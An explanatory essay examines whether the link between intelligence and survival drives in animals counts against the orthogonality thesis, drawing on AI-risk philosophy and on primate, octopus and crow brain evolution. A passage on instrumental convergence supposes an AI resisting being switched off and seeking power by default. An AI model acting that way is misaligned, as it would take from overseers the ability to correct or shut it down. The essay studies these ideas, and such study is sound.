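# Does the link between intelligence and drives in animals count against the orthogonality thesis?

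## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what is the objection from animals?

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any ultimate aim, so a machine far more intelligent than any human could have making paperclips as its only aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous. If the thesis is right, we cannot assume that a machine will be benevolent just because it is intelligent.

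Animals seem to be a problem for the thesis. Crows, octopuses, chimpanzees and humans solve problems in very different ways, yet all seek food, avoid injury and, with some individual exceptions, try to reproduce. Biologists know of no intelligent species without such drives, which serve fitness (survival and reproduction). This pairing of intelligence with fitness-serving drives, called the coupling here, has led some writers to think that intelligence must come with particular goals.

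The debate depends on a few terms that people often use loosely. Intelligence here mostly means skill at finding effective means to ends across varied situations. A cook shows intelligence by getting dinner on the table with a frying pan and a borrowed grill after discovering that the oven is broken. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, as when a grandmother wants her grandchildren to be happy. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, as when people file tax returns to stay out of trouble. A drive is an internal state, such as hunger or fear, that pushes an animal towards or away from something. Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), gives the example of a thirsty animal that travels far and wide to find a water hole.

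Drives and final goals often match, but an animal can have a drive without the corresponding final goal. A dieter, for example, can feel hungry all afternoon without having the goal of eating. The thesis is about final goals, so we can't directly infer anything about it from the observation that every intelligent animal has certain drives.

### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's narrower one

Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can "freely vary", so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which covers prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends.

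Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. A system with very little intelligence might be unable to hold very complicated motivations, because these take memory. To count as having a goal at all, an agent may have to connect that goal to whatever makes its decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also separates the thesis from claims about rationality in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and judged him irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that judgment and says only that such a man could still plan impeccably. In a footnote, he limits the thesis to what is logically possible. Engineers might find it very hard to give a machine the goal they wanted, even if they knew how to make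 it intelligent.

Bostrom comes close to anticipating the objection from animals in one passage. He writes that an extraterrestrial would presumably be a product of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury, predators or offspring and, if it belonged to a social species, perhaps about loyalty and reputation. An artificial mind, he argues, need not care about any of these. Bostrom therefore accepts the link between intelligence and drives in evolved minds, and even expects it on other planets, but denies that it carries over to minds with a different origin. He supports this mostly by pointing out that one can easily conceive of a machine that only counts grains of sand. That is roughly enough to support a claim of logical possibility, but a prediction would need much more.

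In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"), and an agent that wanted this would probably never have become intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong excludes both kinds. He also drops the claim that intelligence and goals "vary freely" over time, which he thinks would be hard to define, and claims only that, within those exclusions, high-intelligence agents "can exist having more or less any final goals". For agents that humans could actually build, he defends the still weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have".

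Armstrong's main argument spells out what denying the thesis involves. Someone who rejects it must say that there is some goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. It follows that a society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design an algorithm with that goal, that no pattern of rewards could train one, and that no evolutionary or environmental pressures could evolve one. The claim about evolution matters for the objection from animals. The objector needs it to be true that no selection anywhere could produce a paperclip maximiser, so the fact that natural selection on Earth never did is not enough. Armstrong discusses animals only in a footnote, where he sets aside octopuses and supercolonies of social insects because his methods could already produce behaviour like theirs.

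### Possibility, cost and frequency

"Any intelligence can go with any goal" can mean several things, and the animal evidence matters much more for some of these meanings than for others. The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to increase the number of paperclips, illustrates the differences.

On the possibility reading, the thesis is that such an agent could exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for this in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, with a story about aliens who offer humans a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan yields and which plans yield more, and both are factual questions. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and reach the same answers. A single example of such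 an agent would prove the thesis on this reading, so no number of animals with ordinary drives can refute it unless they reveal a constraint, meaning a limit on which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist.

The cost reading adds that the only difficulty in building a paperclip maximiser comes from its goal. Some goals are hopeless, such as Yudkowsky's example of making a certain digital fingerprint of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible. That difficulty comes from the goal itself, so it doesn't count against the cost reading. The reading fails only if the agent needs something extra, such as a blind spot that keeps it from noticing how pointless paperclips are and also makes it a worse planner. Animals could matter here because a mind with fitness-serving drives may get some of its competence from them. A mind without those drives would then have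 to get that competence in some other way, which might make it harder to build.

The post *orthogonality is expensive* raises a different objection, that a fully general system uses more resources because it can't specialise in patterns that recur. On this view, complete independence of goals and intelligence is only one end of a trade-off, and it takes a prohibitive amount of resources. This matters for designs that plug goals into one all-purpose reasoner. But the cost reading is about machines like one that only ever makes paperclips, which doesn't need such generality.

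The frequency reading of the thesis is that, among the minds a given process produces, goals do not vary with intelligence. It implies that if a laboratory's training method produced ten thousand AI systems, paperclip maximisers would be as common among the hundred most intelligent as among the hundred least intelligent. Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong argues for this. Bostrom thinks simple goals would be easier to give a machine than human-like ones, and Armstrong expects real builders to aim for a narrow range of the possible goals. The name of the thesis still suggests this reading, because statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated.

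Evidence from animals may support the frequency reading for natural selection. Like Heylighen's thirsty animal, a plant responds to a lack of water, sending its roots deeper to reach the remaining moisture. If organisms with almost no intelligence already pursue ends that serve their fitness, then the broad ends stay much the same as intelligence rises, which is roughly what the frequency reading predicts. Selection narrows the range of goals at both low and high levels of intelligence. More specific goals fit this reading less well, because concerns such as reputation seem to need a fairly capable social mind.

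Writers use the terms "weak" and "strong" orthogonality in different ways. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use them for a distinction about environments, whereas Yudkowsky uses them for a distinction about designs.

| Label | What it asserts | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak", in Yudkowsky | Some possible agent pursues the goal | Possibility |
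| "Strong", in Yudkowsky | That agent is as tractable as its goal | Cost |
| "Weak", in Miller and colleagues | For nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal, some environment permits it | Close to possibility |
| "Strong", in Miller and colleagues | Every environment permits nearly any pairing | None of the three |

The environmental version again involves selection. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser among rivals who can partly read its goals. It ends up with more paperclips if it rewrites itself to value keeping promises, because its rivals will then trust it. If competition is fierce enough, it gives up almost all of its original goal for one that helps it survive. A post of April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, similarly argues that agents whose goals favour intelligence and keeping options open have a "systematic Darwinian advantage", though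 it grants that other combinations are logically possible. Despite the word "strong" in its title, it argues mostly against the frequency reading.

### Which intelligence?

So far, this section has treated intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for AI risk also relies on a second notion. Instrumental intelligence finds good ways to reach a given goal, while general intelligence, the human kind, also includes the ability to step back and ask which goals matter. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win after realising that the point of the game is for both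 of them to enjoy it.

Müller and Cannon accept orthogonality for instrumental intelligence but doubt it for general intelligence. They argue that a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that aim and drop it, and they see no reason why a superintelligence could not do the same. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) with the example of a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, so in most situations it keeps the goal it has. It would switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it made and promised 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return for conversion, but only for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström concludes that all intelligence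 may as well count as instrumental, and that human flexibility about goals could come from confusion about what our goals are.

The reply works well for an agent with one explicit final goal. It is less clear how it applies to people or crows, and Häggström grants that it is debatable whether humans have any final goals.

The force of the animal evidence depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is instrumental, the objector has to show that the ability to find means depends on having certain ends. If it is general and includes reflection on one's aims, the human case begins to count against the objection, because a person who revises her aims on reflection is not finally bound by her evolved ends. Müller and Cannon expect reason to reshape goals, while the objection from animals holds that biology supplies them, so these two doubts about orthogonality cannot simply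 be combined.

### The objection from animals

Stated as an argument, the objection runs:

1. Every intelligence we know of serves ends that natural selection gave it.
2. This is no accident.
3. So intelligence cannot go with arbitrary ends.

Premise 1 is a claim about natural history. Evidence about what animal cognition evolved to do bears on it, as does evidence about whether animals have a general ability or a set of special-purpose tools, which might not be intelligence in the sense the thesis uses. Humans are a difficult case. Armstrong's survey of human motivation includes religious saints, self-cannibals and conceptual artists, and it is hard to show how each of these serves fitness. A defender can reply that such people still act on evolved drives, directed at unusual objects. That is plausible, but it weakens the premise, because it allows ends that are far from anything selection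 favoured.

The objection depends mostly on premise 2. The evidence on it includes studies of patients with impaired emotions and experiments that change what an animal wants and then test whether it keeps its abilities. There are also arguments from philosophy and cognitive science. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell holds that intelligence is inseparable from emotion, and Heylighen holds that a mind without values could not pick out what is relevant. But "no accident" could mean two things. Intelligence might need such ends in order to work, which would be a constraint. Or selection might have produced both the intelligence and the ends in this lineage, which would make the pairing a contingency that could have been otherwise. Either would explain why the coupling has no known exceptions, but only a constraint would support the conclusion.

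The step to the objection's conclusion also depends on what is true of minds that did not evolve, so evidence about how training shapes AI systems, and about the goals those systems end up with, is relevant. Armstrong distinguishes convergence, the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would share one of a small set of goals, from incompleteness, the claim that there are large categories of goals they could not have. The objection needs to establish only incompleteness, which is enough to contradict the thesis.

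Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, an AI researcher and a neuroscientist, start from the same facts but argue that machines will lack dangerous drives because they did not evolve. In a single paper, Heylighen denies that orthogonality applies to large language models, which in his view absorb human values from human text, and also denies that they have any drive of their own towards survival or dominance. The argument that machines will lack dangerous drives works only if intelligence is possible without evolved drives. Anyone who relies on it therefore accepts that the link between intelligence and drives is contingent, at least for the drives in question, and cannot also use those drives as evidence against the possibility reading.

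A machine might resist being switched off even if it had no drive to survive. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals intact, thinking better, having better technology and gaining resources, because these are useful for almost any purpose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the version for power as a "default tendency" to seek it among instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier written of "basic drives" in AI systems. Bostrom finds the term misleading, since people have instrumental reasons to file tax returns but no drive to do so. A rat runs from a cat because it is afraid, whereas a paperclip maximiser would run from a wrecking crew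 because a wrecked machine makes no paperclips. An observer who saw only the running could not tell which kind of reason explained it.

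## What was animal intelligence selected for?

The objection from animals begins with the claim that every known intelligence serves ends that natural selection gave it. Biologists disagree about what those ends were. Some think large brains spread because clever animals dealt better with each other, and others because they found more food or survived more bad seasons. If every intelligent lineage had become intelligent for one narrow purpose, such as outwitting companions, we might suspect intelligence needs an end of that kind. But if lineages became intelligent for different reasons, the only end they share is a much broader one, such as surviving long enough to reproduce.

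When biologists say that selection favoured a capacity for some task, they mean that animals with more of the capacity did the task better and left more descendants as a result. The animals need not have had the task as a goal. A monkey that grooms a companion may want only the contact, even if grooming spread because groomed companions later help the groomer in fights.

Intelligence calls for this sort of explanation because brain tissue uses a lot of energy and large brains take a long time to grow. An animal that is cleverer than it needs to be should therefore lose out to a slightly less clever one that needs less energy and time to grow. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, illustrates the point with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly heard that the kingpins in scrapped Model T cars always had years of life left in them and ordered worse ones. Apes likewise seemed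 to Humphrey to be far more intelligent than they needed to be. In laboratories they solved hard reasoning problems, but he knew of no wild chimpanzee that had used its full reasoning powers on a practical problem. He had also spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where they seemed to have the simplest life of any animal in the forest.

### The social hypothesis

Humphrey counts an animal as intelligent when it changes its behaviour based on valid inference from evidence. He chose this definition because it leaves open how the animal benefits, whereas a phrase like "responding appropriately" assumes that intelligence is useful.

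Humphrey first considers whether intelligence evolved because clever animals invent better ways of getting food, but he doubts that wild apes invent much. Chimpanzees fish termites out of mounds with probes, but when the primatologist Geza Teleki tried this, he couldn't work out in advance which probe to use or where to push it. He had to learn by trial and error and by copying an experienced chimpanzee called Leakey. An animal that can copy a good technique has little need to invent one, so Humphrey thinks skilled foraging may even be a substitute for intelligence.

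But animals that learn by copying have to live in groups. The young need years of protection while they learn, and they need older animals to learn from, so a group comes to include dependants, relatives and rivals who want the same food and mates. Each member gains from keeping the group together and also from getting the better of others in it. To do both, it has to predict how the others will react to what it does. An animal that predicts well gets more food and more mates without losing its place in the group.

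A social animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so if cleverer animals have more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer rivals, which makes still more cleverness worthwhile. Humphrey calls this a "ratchet". He expects it to stop when social life takes up too much time, since an animal that spends all morning socialising has to be twice as productive in the afternoon.

He also thinks that social animals, unlike chess players, have sympathy, by which he means a tendency to make a partner's goals partly their own. On his account, the conditions that produced high intelligence also favoured a particular kind of goal. A critic of orthogonality could use this as strong evidence if all intelligent animals were social.

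In 1988, Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne published primatologists' reports of monkeys and apes deceiving each other, and researchers came to call the competitive version of the social hypothesis the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. Robin Dunbar made the social hypothesis easier to test by comparing average group size with the neocortex ratio, which is the size of the neocortex (a region involved in memory and learning) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. In his 1992 plots, the ratio rises with group size but is unrelated to the share of fruit in the diet. Group size is a rough stand-in for social difficulty because the number of relationships to track grows much faster than the group. Ten animals form 45 pairs, and forty form 780.

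Humphrey recognized from the start that some species seemed not to fit his hypothesis. Wolves have complex societies but perhaps not the intelligence to match, while orang-utans are intelligent but don't have much of a society.

### The ecological hypotheses

According to ecological hypotheses, finding food and staying alive are hard enough problems for natural selection to favor intelligence. Leaves are easy to find, but ripe fruit comes in patches that appear in different places at different times. A monkey that remembers which trees fruit and when wastes less energy searching and arrives before its competitors. Fruit also provides more energy than leaves, so a link between eating fruit and brain size could mean that finding fruit takes intelligence or only that fruit can fuel a large brain.

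Other food is hidden inside skins, shells or soil. Extracting it may take strength and a planned sequence of movements, and an animal that works out how to do it can eat when others go hungry.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which is that large brains evolved because they help animals cope with change. An animal that can alter its behaviour is more likely to survive a drought or a new predator. A large brain delays breeding, but the animal lives longer and so has more years in which to breed. Studies of mammals, birds and amphibians have linked large brains to long lives, although a recent analysis of whales and dolphins found the opposite.

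### What large brains go with in primates

Biologists can't rerun evolution, so they look for patterns across living species. Most of the variation in brain size comes from body size, so they include body mass in the analysis alongside the factors they are studying. They also use an evolutionary tree, because a dozen closely related monkey species may have inherited similar brains from one ancestor and shouldn't count as a dozen independent cases.

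Alex DeCasien took up the question as a doctoral student after noticing that two studies claiming to support the social hypothesis contradicted each other. She recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that one found the largest brains in monogamous primates and the other in species where several males and several females mate within a group. The studies had used different species. She told Smithsonian Magazine that older work drew on 43 species at most, while her team had brain data for more than 140. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared brain size with diet, group size, social system and mating system. After they controlled for body size and ancestry, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and none of the social measures predicted brain size.

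Powell, Isler and Barton, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, tested whether such results hold up when the data change. They used two sets of field data that shared some sources, and in each they related brain size to body mass and five features of a species' way of life. The table gives t values for four of these features. A t value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are statistically significant by the usual test.

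| Feature | Collection 1, 144 species | Collection 2, 104 species | Collection 1, 99 shared species | Collection 2, 99 shared species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger home range | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Active by day | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Diet mostly of leaves | −1.7 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.1 |
| Larger group | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The last two columns cover the same species with the same brain measurements, but their results for diet and home range (the area over which the animals roam) differ. Group size doesn't pass the test in any column. Home range does best overall.

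All these effects are small, which makes them a weak basis for any confident account of what primate intelligence was selected for. Body mass alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in the first collection and 73% in the second, and adding all five features raised those figures only to 80% and 75%. The coefficients from Powell and colleagues' analysis averaging over 1,000 possible primate family trees imply that, at the same body mass, a species with ten times the home range has a brain about 6% larger in one collection and about 10% larger in the other.

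### Why the results change

Some of the trouble comes from the field data. Powell and colleagues note that yellow baboon groups in a single study population ranged from 8 to 44 members, and that home ranges differ about a hundredfold between baboon populations. Using one average per species adds a lot of error, and teams that consult different field studies will get different averages.

The results also depend on which species are included. Much of the evidence for the social hypothesis comes from a set of brain measurements that Heinz Stephan and colleagues published in 1981. When Powell and colleagues restricted both of their collections to the species in that set, the best model included group size and leaf-eating, and adding home range did not improve it. With few species and many candidate factors, a model that fits one sample well can fail on another.

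Researchers also measure brains in different ways. A gorilla's brain is much larger than a capuchin monkey's, but the capuchin has the larger brain for its body size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social behaviour consistently correlates with absolute brain volume and with measures of the neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. The two camps therefore disagree partly about which measure best reflects intelligence, a question that is still unsettled. Even a good measure of the whole brain can hide changes in its parts. Primates that became active by day evolved larger visual regions and smaller olfactory ones, and these changes partly cancel out in the total.

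Later analyses have mostly allowed for both hypotheses. The title of one by Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, gives its conclusion. *Why big brains?* compared primates and carnivores. Diet appeared in all the best-fitting primate models, but two social measures were also associated with brain size. In carnivores, the evidence pointed to ecology. The diet associated with larger brains also differs between the two groups. Among carnivores, flesh-eaters have the largest brains for their size, according to *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans*.

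Biologists who accept a link between eating fruit and having larger brains can still disagree about its cause. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that brains grew in species that relied on large groups, instead of large bodies, for defence against predators, and that brains could grow much only if the species ate more fruit. On this view, social life selected for larger brains, and fruit supplied the energy for them. DeCasien thinks that eating fruit may itself take more intelligence. Powell and colleagues doubt that correlations across species can distinguish a selection pressure from a limit on energy, and the varying results in their table support this doubt.

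Testing behaviour directly avoids some of these problems. MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal got used to finding food in one place and then watched someone move it elsewhere. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, it learned to reach round the side of an opaque cylinder for food and then faced a transparent one. Reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall counted as an error. Absolute brain volume best predicted success, while group size predicted it poorly. Species with more varied diets also did better, especially among primates.

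*The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the dataset but argues that the result doesn't show how self-control evolved. Researchers often use "self-control" to mean giving up a small reward now to get a bigger one later, which is much harder than not bumping into a cylinder. The link with diet may not hold within a species either. A 2025 review, *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, cites a study of pheasants in which the birds that did worse on such tasks had more varied diets.

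Reptiles fit the finding about brain volume. *Lizards and tortoises show evidence of low inhibitory control* reports poor results from these animals, which have very small brains, but also suggests that it may be easier to hold back a hand than a mouth. Crows count against both ideas. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds did as well as great apes on this kind of task, although they have small brains and reach for food with their beaks.

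### Octopuses and crows

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago. Octopuses solve problems, use tools and sometimes play. They also live mostly alone, give their young little or no care after hatching and usually die after breeding once. Basava and colleagues studied 79 species of cephalopod (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and found records of at least occasional cannibalism in 21, with little information either way for the rest. Humphrey's ratchet requires long-term companions who try to outwit each other, so it is hard to see how it could have started in octopuses.

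Basava and colleagues began with a mathematical model in which brains use energy but store useful knowledge. In the model, animals that learn alone can still evolve large brains if learning about their surroundings is useful enough. The model predicts larger brains in rich, complex habitats and no positive link between brain size and social life. The team registered its predictions in advance and searched 3,933 papers for data. Cephalopods that live on or near the sea floor, which the team takes to be richer and more complex than open water, had larger brains for their body length. The standardised estimate was 0.58 (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07), compared with about 0.75 for body length itself. The estimate for sociality was −0.26, but its interval (−0.60 to 0.17) included zero. No octopus in the sample lived in groups, so the team repeated the social analysis with only the 54 squid and cuttlefish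 and got almost the same result.

The team does not claim to have shown a cause. The sea floor differs from open water in many ways besides food supply, and the study measures brain volume, which is only an indirect sign of intelligence. The result is still good evidence against the idea that large brains always come from social life.

Piero Amodio and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2019. The ancestors of octopuses lost their protective shells, which exposed them to predators. An animal without a shell benefits from camouflage, quick decisions and varied ways of escaping, and if it will probably be eaten soon anyway, it does best to breed early and only once. This accounts for both the intelligence of octopuses and their short lives. The cognitive buffer hypothesis has trouble explaining the two together, because it holds that large brains are useful for living longer.

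Humphrey linked intelligence to sympathy, but octopuses also give us reason to doubt that intelligence requires it. They are intelligent, yet they are unlikely to have sympathy because they are solitary and cannibalistic.

Social and ecological pressures work together in crows and their relatives, many of which store food. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of pine seeds each autumn and lives on them through the winter, so a bird that remembers its hiding places well is more likely to survive and feed its chicks. But other birds watch and steal. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported in 2001 that scrub jays which had stolen food themselves moved their own stores after another bird had watched them hide it. Food storing therefore favors both a good memory for places and attention to rivals. Intelligence doesn't require it, though, since jackdaws store very little food and still matched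 the apes.

Complex societies, a fruit diet, food storage and long life are each missing from at least one intelligent lineage. The ends that all intelligent lineages share are eating, avoiding predators and reproducing, which they also share with less intelligent animals such as jellyfish.

### What a capacity evolved for and what it can do

Humphrey and DeCasien disagree about which use of intelligence came first, but both think that people later used it for something it hadn't evolved for. Humphrey suggests that people discovered farming and chemistry through a lucky misapplication of social intelligence. Gardening, for example, has the same give and take as a relationship, because a gardener adjusts her care to how the plants respond to it. He thinks that philosophy and science use essentially the same ability, and that civilisation is too recent for selection to have changed that ability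 much. DeCasien suggests that in humans, selection may have favoured technical skill first, and that people later used the same parts of the brain for social life.

Humphrey thinks the original use of intelligence still affects how people think. Someone who prays for rain is bargaining with the weather as though it were a person. A gambler who keeps betting on red because red keeps losing behaves as if the roulette wheel will eventually give in. If Humphrey is right, intelligence can extend well beyond the problems it was selected to solve, but it leads to characteristic mistakes there.

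Selection may not have favoured large human brains for their own benefits. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage. In the model, selection acts on ovarian follicles at a late stage before ovulation, and brains grow because the genetic changes it favours also enlarge them. This genetic link arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture. His 2018 model with Andy Gardner had given the largest role to ecological challenges and almost none to competition between individuals, which drives Humphrey's ratchet.

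A model that reproduces the fossil record doesn't prove that events happened that way, because a different model might fit equally well. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, propose choosing between such models by how well their predictions match the data, which would at least test rival explanations in the same way. If the follicle model is right, ecology and culture still matter, but large human brains may not have evolved to perform any single task.

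How a capacity evolved is therefore a poor guide to its limits. Laboratory apes, for example, have solved problems that their wild relatives never seemed to face. This is a problem for the view that intelligence can serve only the purposes for which it evolved, whether it consists of many special-purpose tools or one general ability.

A defender of the objection from animals can accept all of this, because a new use for an ability is not the same as a new final goal. As with the saints and artists, an evolved drive may motivate the new use. For example, a mathematician may prove theorems about prime numbers partly to win her colleagues' respect.

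## Is animal intelligence a set of special-purpose tools or a general ability?

A digging wasp measures its burrow before it puts a larva and some food inside. If something interrupts it, the wasp starts the whole routine again. It can't adjust this clever-looking routine or use it for anything else. Some psychologists think that much of human and animal intelligence consists of special-purpose tools, most of them far more sophisticated than the wasp's. Others think that mice, monkeys and people also have a general ability that they can apply to almost any problem.

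The answer matters for the objection from animals because a tool that evolved to serve one goal might work only in a mind that has that goal. If intelligence were just a collection of such tools, a mind with unusual goals might lack the abilities to pursue them.

### What a module is

In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account of special-purpose mental tools, which he called modules. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) summarises his criteria. A module handles one kind of information, works quickly and automatically, and develops without explicit teaching. It also doesn't use what the rest of the mind knows. For example, in one familiar optical illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. Fodor thought that perception worked like this but that reasoning did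 not.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, use "module" more loosely, to mean any mental program that natural selection shaped to solve a particular kind of problem, such as choosing food or avoiding incest. Such a program needn't be fast, automatic or sealed off from other knowledge.

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby also distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems. For example, a desert ant can walk straight home after wandering far in search of food because its nervous system keeps a running total of the distances and directions it has travelled. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to work out solutions to new problems. Cosmides and Tooby believe humans have it, but they find it puzzling that it could evolve at all. They suggest that it arises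 when a mind has many specialised programs and some way of keeping track of where each piece of information applies.

The two meanings of "module" have caused a lot of confusion. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that Fodor and evolutionary psychologists have been describing the mind at different levels. Fodor's modules are the parts of the mind that a person can't control, which makes sense only if we picture a self that controls the rest. Evolutionary psychologists describe a mind made up entirely of mechanisms, including those for careful thought, so for them every part has some specialised function. If Pietraszewski and Wertz are right, the claim that the mind is "massively modular" is compatible with people being able to solve almost any kind of problem.

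### The four-card task

The most famous evidence for a specialised reasoning tool comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show A, T, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other. The task is to say which cards you have to turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

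The answer is A and 7. The A card breaks the rule if there is anything but a 4 on its back, and the 7 card breaks it if there is an A on its back. The 4 card can't break the rule, because any letter may go with a 4. Only about 10% of people choose the right cards, according to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*. Most people choose the A, but many more also choose the 4 than the 7.

Now suppose the cards stand for four people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. The cards read "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". Most people see immediately that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. This puzzle has the same logical form as the letter puzzle, but *Reason and less* reports that correct answers usually rise from roughly 6% to roughly 80%.

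Familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain why people do well with the drinking-age rule. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, report that people do badly even with familiar rules if these merely describe something, such as a rule that a person who eats cereal also drinks orange juice. Only 5–30% of people answer correctly when the rule is descriptive, compared with 65–80% when it offers a benefit in exchange for something and breaking it means cheating. People do just as well when the exchange is bizarre, such as cassava root for a facial tattoo. Children as young as three or four can spot cheaters, and so can Shiwiar hunters and gardeners in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

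Cosmides and Tooby propose that people have a program for detecting cheaters. Trading favours benefits you only if you can stop trading with those who take without giving, so selection should have favoured people who noticed them. This predicts that people will look for cheaters even when logic requires something else. Suppose your neighbour says, "If you wash my car, I'll lend you my bike." Logically, the deal is broken if someone washes the car and doesn't get the bike. A neighbour worried about cheaters would instead check who borrowed the bike and who didn't wash the car. When researchers worded exchanges this way, people chose the cards that would expose cheaters, even though those were logically the wrong ones.

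Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a rival explanation, that people learn a general way of reasoning about permission. When a rule allows an action only if a condition is met, people check those who took the action and those who didn't meet the condition. On their account, cheating on a deal is one case of breaking such a rule, as are breaches of etiquette and bureaucratic rules.

Cosmides and colleagues tested this with three laws of an imaginary tribe. Each law required a person to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle before a different activity: going out at night, staying home at night or taking out the garbage. All three are permission rules, but only going out is much of a benefit to the undergraduates who took part. Each version was given to 25 students, and 80% answered correctly for going out, 52% for staying home and 44% for taking out the garbage. In a separate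 test, 72% answered correctly for the garbage rule when the story presented the rock as protection against a hazard. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this improvement to another specialised program for noticing when people are in danger. They cite evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchanges without impairing reasoning about precautions.

These results count against the view that all permission rules work equally well. But 52% and 44% are still well above the usual range for descriptive rules. Although the groups were small, some of the improvement seems to come from a broader skill with rules about what people may do, and some from the benefit to the rule-breaker.

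It is also unclear whether the improvement has to come from an evolved program. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that the content of a problem also affects how well language models reason, and the Wason task is among its tests. Language models have no ancestors who traded favours, but they learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the effects of a human cheater detector from that text. The result shows that learning can make reasoning depend on content, but not that human children acquire the skill this way.

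Even if people have a cheater detector, they also have other ways to reason. Some people solve the version with letters and numbers, though even people with a lot of training in logic can find it hard. Cosmides and colleagues themselves hold that the human mind contains general-purpose tools for inference "alongside" its specialised ones.

### The iron law and the no-free-lunch theorem

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, thinks specialisation is unavoidable because "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". Brains are tiny compared with the world, so a useful program must ignore almost everything outside its own subject. A mind becomes more intelligent by adding more of these "idiot savants" and learning when to trust each one. For example, Tooby once got halfway up a cliff in the Sierra before his fear of falling set in, when it was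 useless because he had to keep climbing to reach safety. He thinks no single "master algorithm" could replace this collection of programs.

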